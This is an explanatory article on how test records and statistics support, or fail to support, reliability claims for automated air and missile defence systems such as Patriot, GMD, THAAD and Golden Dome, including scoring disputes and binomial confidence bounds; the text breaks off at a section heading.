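# How test results support reliability claims for autonomous detection and response systems in defence

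## What these systems do and how they are tested

An air or missile defence system detects hostile objects in flight, identifies them and tries to stop them before they reach their targets. These objects range from intercontinental ballistic missiles, which travel through space, to small, cheap drones. The defender may destroy them with a missile, gun or laser (a "hard kill") or jam or deceive their guidance (a "soft kill"). A system may protect a single ship or base, a city, or a stretch of border.

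Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. In its 2017 survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted at least 89 countries with such systems. Radars and computers have improved a great deal since the Mark 56, but SIPRI found that the operating principle had not changed. The case for automation is speed. Britain's Rapier missile system took six seconds from detecting a target to launching. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that militaries came to accept automated defence because people often cannot respond in the seconds available.

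Governments buy most of these systems against attacks that may never come, so the claim that they work rests largely on tests.

### From detection to response

A warship's radar detects an incoming missile by sending out radio signals and picking up the reflections. One reflection gives little more than a position at one moment, so software links successive reflections into a track, an estimate of where the object is, how fast it is moving and where it will be next. The software can mistakenly join reflections from two different objects or build a track from interference.

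The system then classifies the object, and the rules can be simple. Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is a last line of defence for ships. According to SIPRI, its control system checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is within a range the crew can adjust. The gun fires only at objects that meet these conditions, but the checks do not establish what the object is. Larger systems often add "identification, friend or foe", a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. An aircraft that doesn't answer could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder, so crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system.

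Classification is harder in some airspace than in others. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. He contrasts Patriot with Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely.

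Once the software has a list of threats, it ranks them and assigns weapons. A close-in gun generally engages the object that will hit first. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, estimates where each rocket will land to judge whether to intercept it. Holding fire can therefore be the correct output, which matters when scoring a test.

Then the weapon acts. A gun fires a burst of shells. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a longer process for GMD, the US system against intercontinental missiles. Fire control software combines data from sensors on land, at sea and in space and supports the decision to launch. A three-stage rocket carries a "kill vehicle" towards the target and releases it, and the kill vehicle uses its own sensors to find the warhead and collide with it. The kill vehicle therefore has to solve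 a second, smaller detection and tracking problem in flight.

Finally, a person or a program judges whether the shot worked. If that judgment is wrong, the defender either stops shooting at a missile that is still coming or wastes ammunition on debris.

Leave that last judgement aside and count five steps: detection, tracking, classification, weapon assignment and interception. Suppose each succeeds 95 times in 100, and that the failures are independent of one another. The chance that all five succeed is

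0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

Nearly one object in four gets through, although no step fails more than one time in twenty. Every step would need a success rate of about 0.99 for the whole chain to reach 0.95.

The calculated success rate depends partly on the assumption that the steps fail independently. If each of the five steps fails in 5 per cent of engagements and no two failures coincide, the chain succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If all the failures fall on the same engagements, for example because heavy jamming defeats every step at once, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Only trials of the whole chain can show where in that range a system sits, because success rates for the separate steps do not show how often failures coincide.

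An error at one stage can also carry through to later stages. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference during the 2003 invasion of Iraq led a Patriot unit's equipment to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot launched an interceptor at the false track. The interceptor worked, but with no missile to find, it homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

Firing a second interceptor raises the final step's probability of success from 0.95 to 0.9975 if the two shots are independent. The probability for the whole chain rises only from 0.77 to 0.81, because the four earlier steps cap it there. *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (Wilkening, 2000) accordingly separates the interceptor's chance of a kill from the chance of detecting, tracking and classifying the warhead.

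Even the gain from 0.77 to 0.81 may be optimistic. In *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that a component may fail in every interceptor of a given type, or that an enemy's countermeasures may confuse the whole defence. Either would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several interceptors or sensors fail together, and a second shot would not protect against it. The group also thinks 0.95 for a single GMD shot would be very difficult to achieve, because so many major systems have to work both alone and together.

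### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

Automation means that a machine carries out a step that a person would otherwise perform. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls a machine autonomous if someone has delegated a task to it and it can do that task without outside control. Machine learning is a way of building software in which the program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. People constantly confuse these three terms, which causes serious problems in testing.

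Autonomous response does not require machine learning, as Patriot shows. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. People in this field call the automatic mode autonomous response, meaning that once someone has activated the system, it selects and engages targets without further human action (US rules on autonomous weapons use nearly the same wording). One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, which dates it to the early 1970s or before. A component can also use machine learning without being autonomous. For example, a program trained on thousands of images might label objects on a screen for an operator who alone can fire.

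In the fielded systems described here, machines already do most of the detecting, tracking and ranking. The systems differ mainly in who gives the order to shoot:

- **Phalanx** can run the entire sequence. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact sheet, lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment as functions that the gun performs by itself. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally fire without waiting for approval, because they are the last line of defence.
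- **Aegis**, the combat system on many US warships, offers several modes. SIPRI reports that crews keep the fully automatic one for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.
- **Patriot and Iron Dome** crews choose the mode according to the threat and the circumstances.
- **Counter-drone defence** partly reuses older weapons. The current version of Phalanx has an added electro-optical sensor, which lets it engage drones, helicopters and small boats as well as missiles.

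The human is commonly described as "in the loop" if the machine must wait for a person's approval, "on the loop" if a person supervises it and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if nobody approves or supervises its actions. One system may switch between these modes in a single day, so the Department of Defense wants testers to examine the transitions too.

Machine learning can help most with classification. Speed and heading are enough to identify an anti-ship missile, since little else over the sea moves like one. They are much less useful for telling a small drone from a large bird, and a program trained on camera images or radar signatures may do better at that than a written rule. The guidebook's example is a driverless ground vehicle in which a learned component interprets the video, a conventional rule-based program plans the route, and a third component turns both outputs into steering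 and braking. A drone defence could be built the same way, with a learned classifier passing its results to hand-written fire-control software.

Rule-based parts are easier for testers to reason about than learned ones. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, says that systems programmed to detect, track and engage without human intervention usually face specific kinds of target in uncluttered settings, and so behave in largely predictable ways. If such a system handles a target at 300 metres per second and another at 500, an engineer can read the rules to judge how it would handle one at 400. A learned component may have no rules that an engineer can read. The Department of Defense lists unknown performance in untested scenarios among the difficulties of such "black box" parts. It recommends testing them first alone and then inside the complete system, much as aircraft makers test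 flight controls before and after installing them.

### Kinds of test

Evidence for a defence system comes in several forms, which differ greatly in cost and realism. The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), independently assesses US weapons. Its fiscal year 2025 chapter on missile defence, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, contains examples of nearly every form.

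Simulation is the cheapest way to test these systems. Engineers model the radar, the interceptor and the attacking missile in software. They can then run the engagement as often as they like, including with raids too large to stage on any test range. The results are only as accurate as the models, so the Pentagon requires accreditation, an official finding that a simulation is good enough for one stated use.

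A hardware-in-the-loop ground test connects real equipment and feeds it artificial signals. Nothing flies, but the test can expose faults in how radars, command networks and launchers exchange data. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops most American missile defences and runs their tests, held one in August 2025 to assess new functions of a large radar in Alaska as part of homeland defence.

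In a tracking test with a simulated shot, a real radar follows a real target, but the interceptor exists only in software. The US Missile Defense Agency ran such a test in June 2025 with a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile. The Alaskan radar acquired and tracked the target, and the command network passed the data to the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which simulated an intercept. Three months earlier, the Navy's Aegis system had tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic target and engaged it with a simulated missile, as a rehearsal for a live attempt. Such tests exercise the early steps, such as detection and tracking, under real conditions, but they provide no evidence that an actual interceptor would have hit.

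A live intercept test supplies that evidence, since a real interceptor flies at a real target. In December 2024 the MDA launched an interceptor from Guam and hit a medium-range ballistic missile target in mid-flight. But a hit does not always mean that the whole chain worked. According to CSIS, in the first successful intercept of the programme that became GMD, in 1999, the interceptor was guided close to the target by data from the test range instead of the system's own sensors and command equipment. The kill vehicle then found its own way to a collision. The test therefore gave good evidence about the final approach but almost none about the earlier steps. A Patriot test in June 2025 covered much more of the chain. DOT&E wrote that the system had to "search, detect, track, classify, engage, and kill" a manoeuvring target that carried electronic jamming equipment.

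Live shots are scarce. DOT&E's table for fiscal 2025 has 22 entries, and in only three of them did anyone fire an interceptor at a target. (All 22 came before the June 2026 test of Golden Dome, the planned US homeland shield.)

In an operational test, a system's ordinary users operate a production-like version under conditions meant to resemble combat. A developmental test is meant to find and fix faults while engineers are still building the system. A full operational test with live firing ranks one level above a live intercept test in cost and realism. However, the Pentagon uses "operational" more loosely, so a system can pass an operational test without anything being fired. In September 2025 the MDA delivered results from Aegis simulations that counted as operational testing, whereas the live Patriot shot in June was developmental.

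Combat provides the most realistic evidence, but nobody controls the conditions, and those who hold the data may not share it. DOT&E credits Patriot with "some capability" against a salvo of missiles that Iran fired at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. It does not assess Patriot's record in Ukraine because it has no access to the US Army's data. Manufacturers' figures also need careful interpretation. Deveraux quotes a statement by Raytheon, which makes Patriot, that five nations have used the system in more than 250 combat engagements. An engagement is an attempt to stop a target, and the statement does not include the number of successes.

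### Reliability, effectiveness and availability

Reliability, in the sense used from here on, is the probability that a system does its stated task under stated conditions. Many engineers mean something narrower by the word, namely freedom from breakdown. Availability is the share of time in which the system is ready to work when someone needs it. For equipment that fails and gets repaired, the usual estimate is

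availability = average time between failures ÷ (average time between failures + average repair time).

A radar that runs for 400 hours between failures and then needs 100 hours of repair is available 80 per cent of the time. Effectiveness, which is broader than reliability or availability, is how far the system achieves its military purpose against a real opponent, who may adapt.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. THAAD, a US Army system against short- to intermediate-range ballistic missiles, took part in the defence of Israel in fiscal 2025, and DOT&E judges that it has shown it can intercept and destroy such missiles. In the same assessment, DOT&E says the MDA and the Army are still working on "component reliability shortfalls", where "reliability" seems to mean only that parts keep working. The Phalanx gun could have the opposite problem. If it almost never missed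 a target inside its preset band of speeds, it would be reliable against its stated targets, but an enemy who sent something slower would get past it every time until the crew changed the setting.

A system can also become unavailable for reasons that maintenance logs do not record. After the F-18 loss in 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The condition of the radars and launchers had not changed, but Hawley considers that the order effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission.

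The overall chance of stopping an object is the chain's success rate multiplied by the proportion of time the equipment is running. If the five-step chain succeeds 77 per cent of the time when the equipment is running, and the equipment is running 80 per cent of the time, the system has about a 62 per cent chance of stopping an object that arrives at a random moment. The chance is lower if an attacker learns when the radar is down and attacks then.

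## Stating the claim and deciding which trials count as successes

To test a claim that a defence system works, one has to know what would count as failure. The claim should therefore give a probability of success and specify five things: the outcome that counts as success, the unit (one shot, one target or one raid), the version of the system, the operating envelope (the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work) and the confidence that the tests justify. An invented claim in this form might read:

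> Version 4 of the system, operated by its ordinary crew, destroys at least 90 per cent of subsonic cruise missiles that arrive one at a time, in any weather and without jamming. The tests support this at 80 per cent confidence.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise very different success rates for the same weapon, depending on whether it counts shots, targets or whole attacks. Suppose an interceptor destroys its target in 80 per cent of shots. If the crew fires two at each target and the shots fail independently, the defence destroys 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 per cent of targets. If ten targets arrive together and the crew again fires two at each, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 per cent.

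The outcome that counts as a success also needs a definition. A base commander might be satisfied if jamming sends a drone into an empty field, but a ballistic missile that an interceptor knocks off course may still land on a town.

Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, points out that no interceptor has a single "kill probability", because the chance of destroying a warhead varies with the geometry of the interception, the time of day (which changes how warm the target looks to an infrared sensor), debris from the launch and any countermeasures. Grego also insists that confidence is a number calculated from the test results, whereas officials often use the word in its everyday sense. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) states that testing has "given us confidence in the basic design,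 effectiveness, and operational capability" of American missile defences, but gives no confidence level.

### The Golden Dome test of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced that the first milestone test of Golden Dome had been a "full mission success". In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit (2026), he wrote that the Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat system (DDAD) had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated a multitude of incoming threats". Hegseth, who had watched the test, said the system had defeated every threat. The Pentagon provided no technical details, according to The Debrief's *U.S. Tests Directed Energy Weapon as Golden Dome Missile Shield Advances*.

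Compared with the form above, the announcement leaves most of the entries blank:

| Part of the claim | What Hegseth disclosed | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The system "defeated" or "eliminated" the threats | Whether it destroyed them, disabled them or sent them off course |
| Unit | "A multitude" of threats, all defeated | The number of targets, shots and misses |
| Version | The name DDAD, and the use of directed energy (a laser or microwave beam, for example) | The sensors, weapons and software release |
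| Operating envelope | Drones and cruise missiles | Their speed, size and spacing, the weather, any jamming |
| Human role | The system acted "autonomously", and "elite warfighters" took part | Whether a person approved each engagement or stepped in |
| Confidence | Nothing | A success probability and a confidence level |

"Every threat" could mean ten out of ten or 300 out of 300, and the second result would support a much stronger reliability claim. The announcement also doesn't specify whether each threat took only one shot. "Autonomously" might mean that the system fired without human approval, or that it aimed each shot and a soldier approved it.

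In August, Gen. Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told reporters that the programme had held two tests, one of them at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, but he did not identify the equipment. He said both had shown that the programme's sensors, command systems and weapons would be effective against threats "as they are currently designed", according to Aerospace America's *Guetlein Golden Dome has first operational site and completed two tests* (2026). He also called the White Sands test "a fraction" of what his office must do to deliver the system in 2028. That test took place in June, so it was presumably the one Hegseth attended.

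Guetlein's deputy, Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson, described the purpose of the two tests more narrowly. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), he said the tests were meant to validate software and "sensor-to-shooter linkages", the connections that carry target data from a radar to a weapon. He said they were also meant to strain the test ranges more than ever before.

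Gibson's account makes "full mission success" more believable but less impressive. If the mission was to show that new software can pass data between sensors and weapons that had not worked together before, one good day of testing can accomplish it. But engineers can check a data link without difficult targets, and a working link is only one part of the chain from detection to interception. Guetlein's conclusion that the weapons will be effective goes well beyond what such a test can show. Gibson said the office wants "to learn where failure is" in the larger tests planned for the coming year, and a flawless test gives engineers little help with that.

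The word "first" also needs care, because Guetlein said in September that the programme had tested its command-and-control capability twice, once the previous December and once in the summer, both times successfully. MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* quotes him in the same speech explaining why the programme says so little about its design in public: "we don't want to give the adversary a heads up". He said that the programme does share the design with its stakeholders, so they may be able to judge matters that outsiders cannot. But a programme can keep design details secret and still publish its test results. In May 2002 the MDA classified the details of the targets in its tests of GMD, the system against intercontinental missiles, but kept publishing the hits and misses.

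### One record, several percentages

The same set of tests can give different success rates. In the summer of 2014, the US Missile Defense Agency counted nine successes in 17 intercept tests of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, or 53 per cent. Grego did not count one of those nine, FTG-02, as a success, which gave eight, or 47 per cent.

The first intercept test of a production-type Ground-based Midcourse Defense interceptor took place on 1 September 2006. The interceptor was launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California against a target missile from Kodiak Island in Alaska. Lt. Gen. Henry Obering, then the director of the Missile Defense Agency, called the test "a total success" the same day. J. Michael Gilmore, the head of the Pentagon's test office, scored it as a hit but told Congress in March 2012 that it "did not achieve a kill". The kill vehicle had struck the warhead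 a "glancing blow", and later analysis indicated that such a blow would not have destroyed it.

The MDA still counts FTG-02 as a success. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the agency argues in part that an intercept was not a primary objective of the test. Grego replies that if an intercept was not the aim, the test arguably does not belong on a list of intercept tests, and that Obering had told a Senate hearing that an intercept was a secondary objective.

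Grego's score is better for a claim about defence, because GMD's kill vehicle carries no explosive and has to destroy the warhead by colliding with it. The MDA's score would suit a narrower claim, that the kill vehicle can find a warhead in space and reach it. The US Army applied the stricter standard to a similar case in 2002. It first reported that a Patriot PAC-3 interceptor had destroyed a missile target, then announced that the interceptor had touched the target without destroying it, and did not count the engagement as a success.

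Leaving out every test without an intercept objective would hardly change the overall rate. The MDA lists two such GMD tests: FTG-02, which it counts as a success, and IFT-13c in 2004, which it counts as a failure because the interceptor never left its silo. Without both, the 2014 record is eight successes in 15 tests, still 53 per cent. Leaving out only FTG-02 gives 50 per cent.

Other reasonable-sounding rules produce other figures from the same history:

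| Rule applied to tests up to June 2014 | Record | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MDA's count for GMD | 9 of 17 | 53% |
| FTG-02 counted as a failure | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| FTG-02 left out | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| FTG-02 and IFT-13c left out | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| MDA's count, plus the "no test" FTG-03 as a failure | 9 of 18 | 50% |
| Production-type interceptors only, MDA's scoring | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Production-type interceptors only, FTG-02 a failure | 3 of 7 | 43% |
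| GMD pooled with shorter-range systems since 2001 | 65 of 81 | 80% |

The first ten GMD intercept tests, from 1999 to 2005, used prototype interceptors with substitute parts, and five of the tests failed. The United States would not fire those prototypes in a war, so there is a good case for leaving these tests out. The remaining seven tests used two kinds of kill vehicle, the CE-I and the CE-II. By the MDA's scoring, the CE-I hit in three of four attempts and the CE-II in one of three. The CE-I that failed in 2013 also differed from earlier ones, with 24 or 25 improvements. Counting only the tests of a more specific version makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer trials.

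**Target failures.** In May 2007 the target in FTG-03 malfunctioned after launch, so nobody fired an interceptor. The MDA calls this a "no test" and counts it as neither a success nor an attempt. That is reasonable, because the interceptor had no chance to succeed or fail. The rule matters more for THAAD, which by August 2021 had 16 successes in 16 attempts, plus four "no tests". Counting those four as failures would lower THAAD's success rate to 80 per cent because of faults in its targets.

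A target can also malfunction in a way that helps the defence. In FTG-05, in December 2008, the target failed to release its two countermeasures. The interceptor hit, and the MDA recorded a success. The hit was a success against a bare warhead, but the planned trial against a warhead with countermeasures never took place. A "no test" rule that covers only faults that stop a launch will miss such cases.

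A success count depends on whether the unit is the test or the interceptor. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2019), which runs to December 2018, lists ten GMD successes in 18 attempts. The August 2021 edition lists 12 in 19, although the agency had added only one test, FTG-11 in March 2019. The U.S. Army's *National Guard Soldiers at forefront of most significant test in missile defense history* (2019) describes that test as a salvo of two interceptors launched at one target built to resemble an intercontinental missile. The first interceptor hit the target and the second then hit a piece of the remaining debris, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Missile Defense Agency complete historic missile interceptors test*.

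The most likely explanation is that the MDA counted one test with two successful interceptors as two successes but only one attempt. The 2021 edition also lists eight failures, which together with the 12 successes make 20 attempts, not 19. The success rate is 58 per cent if counted by test (11 of 19) and 60 per cent if counted by interceptor (12 of 20). The published figures mix the two units and give 63 per cent (12 of 19). The error is small, but every later total that starts from 12 of 19 will include it.

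The highest success rates come from pooling GMD with Aegis, THAAD and Patriot. The MDA reported 86 hits in 105 attempts by December 2018 and 92 in 112 by August 2021, both about 82 per cent. GMD's own rate in the 2018 figures was 56 per cent. Most of the gap arises because the other systems, which face shorter-range missiles, have better records. The pooled count also starts in 2001, which leaves out GMD's first three tests, two of which failed.

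The pooled rate also depends little on GMD's performance. GMD contributed nine hits between 2001 and 2018. If all nine had been misses, the pooled record would still have been 77 of 105, or 73 per cent, even though one of the systems included had never worked. The pooled figure may describe the output of the MDA's test programme, but it does not measure how likely GMD is to stop a missile.

### The endgame argument

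In June 2002 Lt. Gen. Ronald Kadish, then the MDA's director, offered a more favourable reading of a disappointing test record. American hit-to-kill weapons, which destroy a target by colliding with it, had hit in 22 of 41 tests (54 per cent). Many of the failures had happened early, when a booster or connector failed. In the 25 tests that reached the "endgame", the final phase in which the interceptor detects its target and steers into it, it hit 22 times (88 per cent). Kadish had argued the year before that success in the endgame proved that the critical technologies were "in hand", and that nobody should therefore doubt the feasibility of missile defence.

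In *An Assessment of the Missile Defense Agency's “Endgame Success” Argument*, Lewis and Gronlund (2002) reviewed the public accounts of the tests and first objected to how Kadish had sorted the failures. Using his definition of the endgame, they found six more failures that belonged in it. In 1983, for example, a cooling fault blinded the infrared sensor in the first test of an early programme, the Homing Overlay Experiment. Kadish placed that failure before the endgame, but he placed a very similar cooling fault in a GMD test of January 2000 within it. Adding the six failures lowers the success rate to 22 of 31, or 71 per cent.

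They then removed Patriot PAC-3 and its predecessors. PAC-3 works low in the atmosphere, homes by radar and steers with the help of the air. The "midcourse" weapons, which were the subject of the political argument, work mostly in space, home by infrared sensor and steer with thrusters. For midcourse weapons alone the endgame rate was 11 of 18, or 61 per cent. Only 18 of 27 midcourse tests had reached the endgame, so the overall success rate was

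18/27 × 11/18 = 11/27 ≈ 41 per cent.

Some of the sorting is open to argument. Lewis and Gronlund had no access to classified data, and they concede that one of their six cases, a kill vehicle whose battery left it without power, might seem unfair to include. Without that case, the midcourse endgame rate would be 11 of 17, or 65 per cent. The overall rate of 41 per cent does not depend on the sorting, because every miss counts as a failure whichever phase it begins in.

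Whether 61 or 41 per cent is the right figure depends on the claim. A designer who wants to know whether the homing method works can reasonably exclude tests in which homing never started. Those tests count as failures if the claim is about defending a city, because a kill vehicle that doesn't separate from its rocket can't protect anyone. Kadish regarded many of the early failures as engineering and integration problems that did not count against the technology. Lewis and Gronlund answer that faults of this kind also caused the endgame failures. Engineers had planned every test so that working equipment would hit, so every miss came from a malfunction or an error. Excluding all such faults would give any weapon a success rate of 100 per cent.

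The early faults did not disappear after the prototypes, which weakens Kadish's reasoning. Nine days after the date on Lewis and Gronlund's paper, a GMD kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster. In the next two intercept tests, in 2004 and 2005, the interceptor did not leave its silo. None of these three tests reached the endgame, so a score limited to the endgame would not have changed despite three consecutive failures. In 2013, another kill vehicle failed to separate, this time from a production-type booster.

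### Hitting the missile or hitting the warhead

FTG-02 raised the question of how hard an interceptor must hit, and a 2010 dispute over the SM-3 raised the question of where. Aegis ships fire the SM-3 at ballistic missiles in space. Theodore Postol of MIT and George Lewis of Cornell argued that it had struck the target missile's body rather than its warhead in several tests that the Pentagon called successful. By that stage the body is mostly an empty rocket, and the warhead is the part that does the damage.

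In *Official Cites Flaws in Reports on Missile Defense Tests* (Graham, 2010), a Defense Department news story, MDA spokesman Richard Lehner replied that the two critics had relied on partial data. He distinguished two kinds of target. On some missiles, the warhead stays attached to the body throughout the flight. He said a collision at 6,000 to 8,000 miles per hour releases enough energy to obliterate such a target wherever the interceptor strikes. On other missiles, the warhead separates and then becomes the primary target.

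So the two sides agreed about separated warheads. They disagreed about whether an attached warhead survives a hit elsewhere on the missile, which is a factual question. Lewis had raised it before. He and Gronlund noted in 2002 that in two sea-based tests that year the interceptor had apparently hit near the middle of a target more than 10.5 metres long, and that in a real attack the warhead might well have survived. Lehner's argument from energy is plausible, since a collision at that speed is extremely violent. But Graham's account contains no measurement of what happened to a warhead, real or simulated, and a violent collision at one end of a long object does not by itself establish the condition of the other end. An instrumented dummy warhead on the target would have provided much better evidence than either side offered. (Analysts had already fought over the same distinction after Patriot's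 engagements with Iraqi missiles in 1991.)

Even if Lehner was right, the SM-3 successes support a claim only about the kind of target the Navy used. Hitting a missile with its warhead attached does not show that the interceptor can pick out and hit a separated warhead, which is much smaller.

### Scoring rules to fix before a test

Most of these arguments began because somebody decided what a result meant after seeing it. Testers can prevent many of them by writing down a few rules before the launch:

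1. **Define success as something that instruments can observe.** For a hit-to-kill weapon this could be the destruction of the warhead, established by sensors on the target or by tracking the debris. The rule should name the evidence and give a default score for cases in which the evidence is missing.
2. **Use one unit throughout.** If the unit is the interceptor, a salvo of two is two attempts. If it is the target, the same salvo is one attempt with at most one success.
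3. **Declare beforehand whether the attempt counts.** An attempt that would not count as a failure if it missed must not count as a success if it hits.
4. **State when the trial begins, and include every fault in the defence after that moment.** A launcher that jams and an operator who presses the wrong button belong in the score. The MDA already does this in places: it records two Aegis failures that it attributes to operator error, one of them in a test where no interceptor took off.
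5. **Limit "no test" to faults outside the defence, and publish the number.** Somebody who does not know whether the interceptor hit should make the ruling. If the fault made the target easier, the result belongs with trials against easier targets.
6. **Start a new count when the design changes materially.** Engineers may have good reasons to carry old results over to a new version, but they should state those reasons and show the separate counts beside any combined figure.

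Strict rules for counting successes may lead managers who fear a bad score to choose easier tests, even though engineers can learn a great deal from a developmental test that misses its target. Keeping two records would reduce that pressure. The first would list the engineering objectives that each test met, and the second would contain only the trials that count towards the stated success probability. FTG-02 could appear in the first record as a useful first flight from Vandenberg and in the second as a failure to destroy a warhead. The June 2026 test of Golden Dome could appear in the first record as a successful check of software and data links, but it could not enter the second until the programme disclosed how many targets the system had engaged and how it defined defeating them.

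## Working out what a given number of trials can show

Once testers have agreed which trials count and which of them succeeded, they can summarise the results as two numbers, such as four successes in four trials. A system that never misses would always produce that record, but one that hits only 60 per cent of the time would also produce it in about 13 per cent of four-trial tests. The more trials there are, the less likely a mediocre system is to do this well by luck.

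### The binomial model

The standard calculation treats a trial like the toss of a biased coin. If a system has reliability R, the probability that it succeeds exactly s times in n trials is

P(s) = n! / [s! (n − s)!] × Rˢ × (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

The product of the last two terms is the probability of one particular sequence with s hits, and the fraction is the number of such sequences. If R is 0.6, for example, the chance of exactly three hits in four trials is 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 ≈ 0.35.

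The model assumes that R is the same in every trial and that trials are independent, so one result does not change the chances of the next. Neither assumption fits missile defence well. The Los Angeles Times' *$40-billion missile defense system proves unreliable* (2014) reported that workers built each GMD kill vehicle by hand and no two were identical. Engineers who had worked on the system conceded that a successful test might therefore not predict how other interceptors would perform. The model still works if testers draw interceptors at random from the silos, and R is then the average for the whole stock. If they select or specially prepare the interceptors they fire, R describes only interceptors chosen or prepared in that way.

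### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system has succeeded in all n of its trials. If its reliability were R, the chance of such a clean record would be Rⁿ. Testers rule out any value of R that would make the record too improbable, and they express "too improbable" as 1 − C, where C is the confidence. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the number of trials needed to show a reliability of at least R:

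n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounding up.

| Reliability to be shown | Trials at 80% confidence | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

These are the smallest possible numbers, because they allow no failures. Even so, they are too large for the most expensive systems. The Los Angeles Times put the cost of one failed GMD test in January 2010 at about $200 million, so 29 such tests would cost nearly $6 billion. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated in 2016 that the MDA had run fewer than one GMD intercept test a year since the end of 2002. At that rate, 29 tests would take more than 29 years.

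*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through the trials without a failure. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely the system was to meet it before testing.

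The confidence level is a convention, and it greatly affects how many trials are needed. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016) note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components. At that level, seven trials without a failure would be enough to claim a reliability of 0.90.

Zero-failure tests also often fail good systems. A system with a true reliability of 0.95 has only a 23 per cent chance of completing 29 trials without a miss, so it would usually fail a test meant to show 0.90. Even a system with a reliability of 0.99 would fail about one time in four. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calls the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Reducing both risks at once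 takes more trials.

A long record of trials can be much weaker evidence than it appears if the trials depend on one another. If a gun shoots down 20 drones out of 20 in one afternoon and the trials are independent, the result supports a reliability of 0.86 at 95 per cent confidence. But the clear weather and that day's radar settings may have guaranteed every hit, so that on another day the gun would have missed all 20. In that extreme case the afternoon amounts to a single trial, and one success supports a reliability of only 0.05 at the same confidence. The reliability that the result supports probably lies between these figures, and the testers can narrow the gap by spreading the same 20 shots over several days and places.

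### Small records and records with misses

The same formula gives a 95 per cent lower confidence bound on reliability when a system has no recorded failures. For four hits in four trials, R⁴ = 0.05 gives R ≈ 0.47, so the record is compatible with a system that misses about half the time. THAAD's 16 hits in 16 attempts by August 2021 give a bound of 0.83, which is strong by the standards of missile defence but still below the raw success rate of 100 per cent.

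When there are misses, analysts add up binomial probabilities to find a 95 per cent interval for the system's reliability. The lower end is the reliability at which a system would do at least this well only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is the reliability at which it would do this badly or worse only 2.5 per cent of the time. For 12 hits in 21 attempts, a record much like GMD's, the interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.78.

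An interval also shows how much a scoring dispute matters. If FTG-02, the 2006 test in which the interceptor struck a glancing blow, counts as a success, GMD's record as of 2014 is nine hits in 17 tests and the interval is 0.28 to 0.77. Counting it as a failure changes the interval to 0.23 to 0.72. The dispute moves each end by about 0.05, which is small compared with the interval's width of about 0.49.

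Testers who expect some misses can allow for them in the plan. Showing reliability of at least 0.90 at 90 per cent confidence takes 22 trials with no misses, 38 with one or 52 with two. Testers have to choose one plan in advance. If they plan 22 trials, see a miss and then extend the series to 38, they have given themselves two chances to pass, so their real confidence is below 90 per cent.

### Firing several interceptors at one warhead

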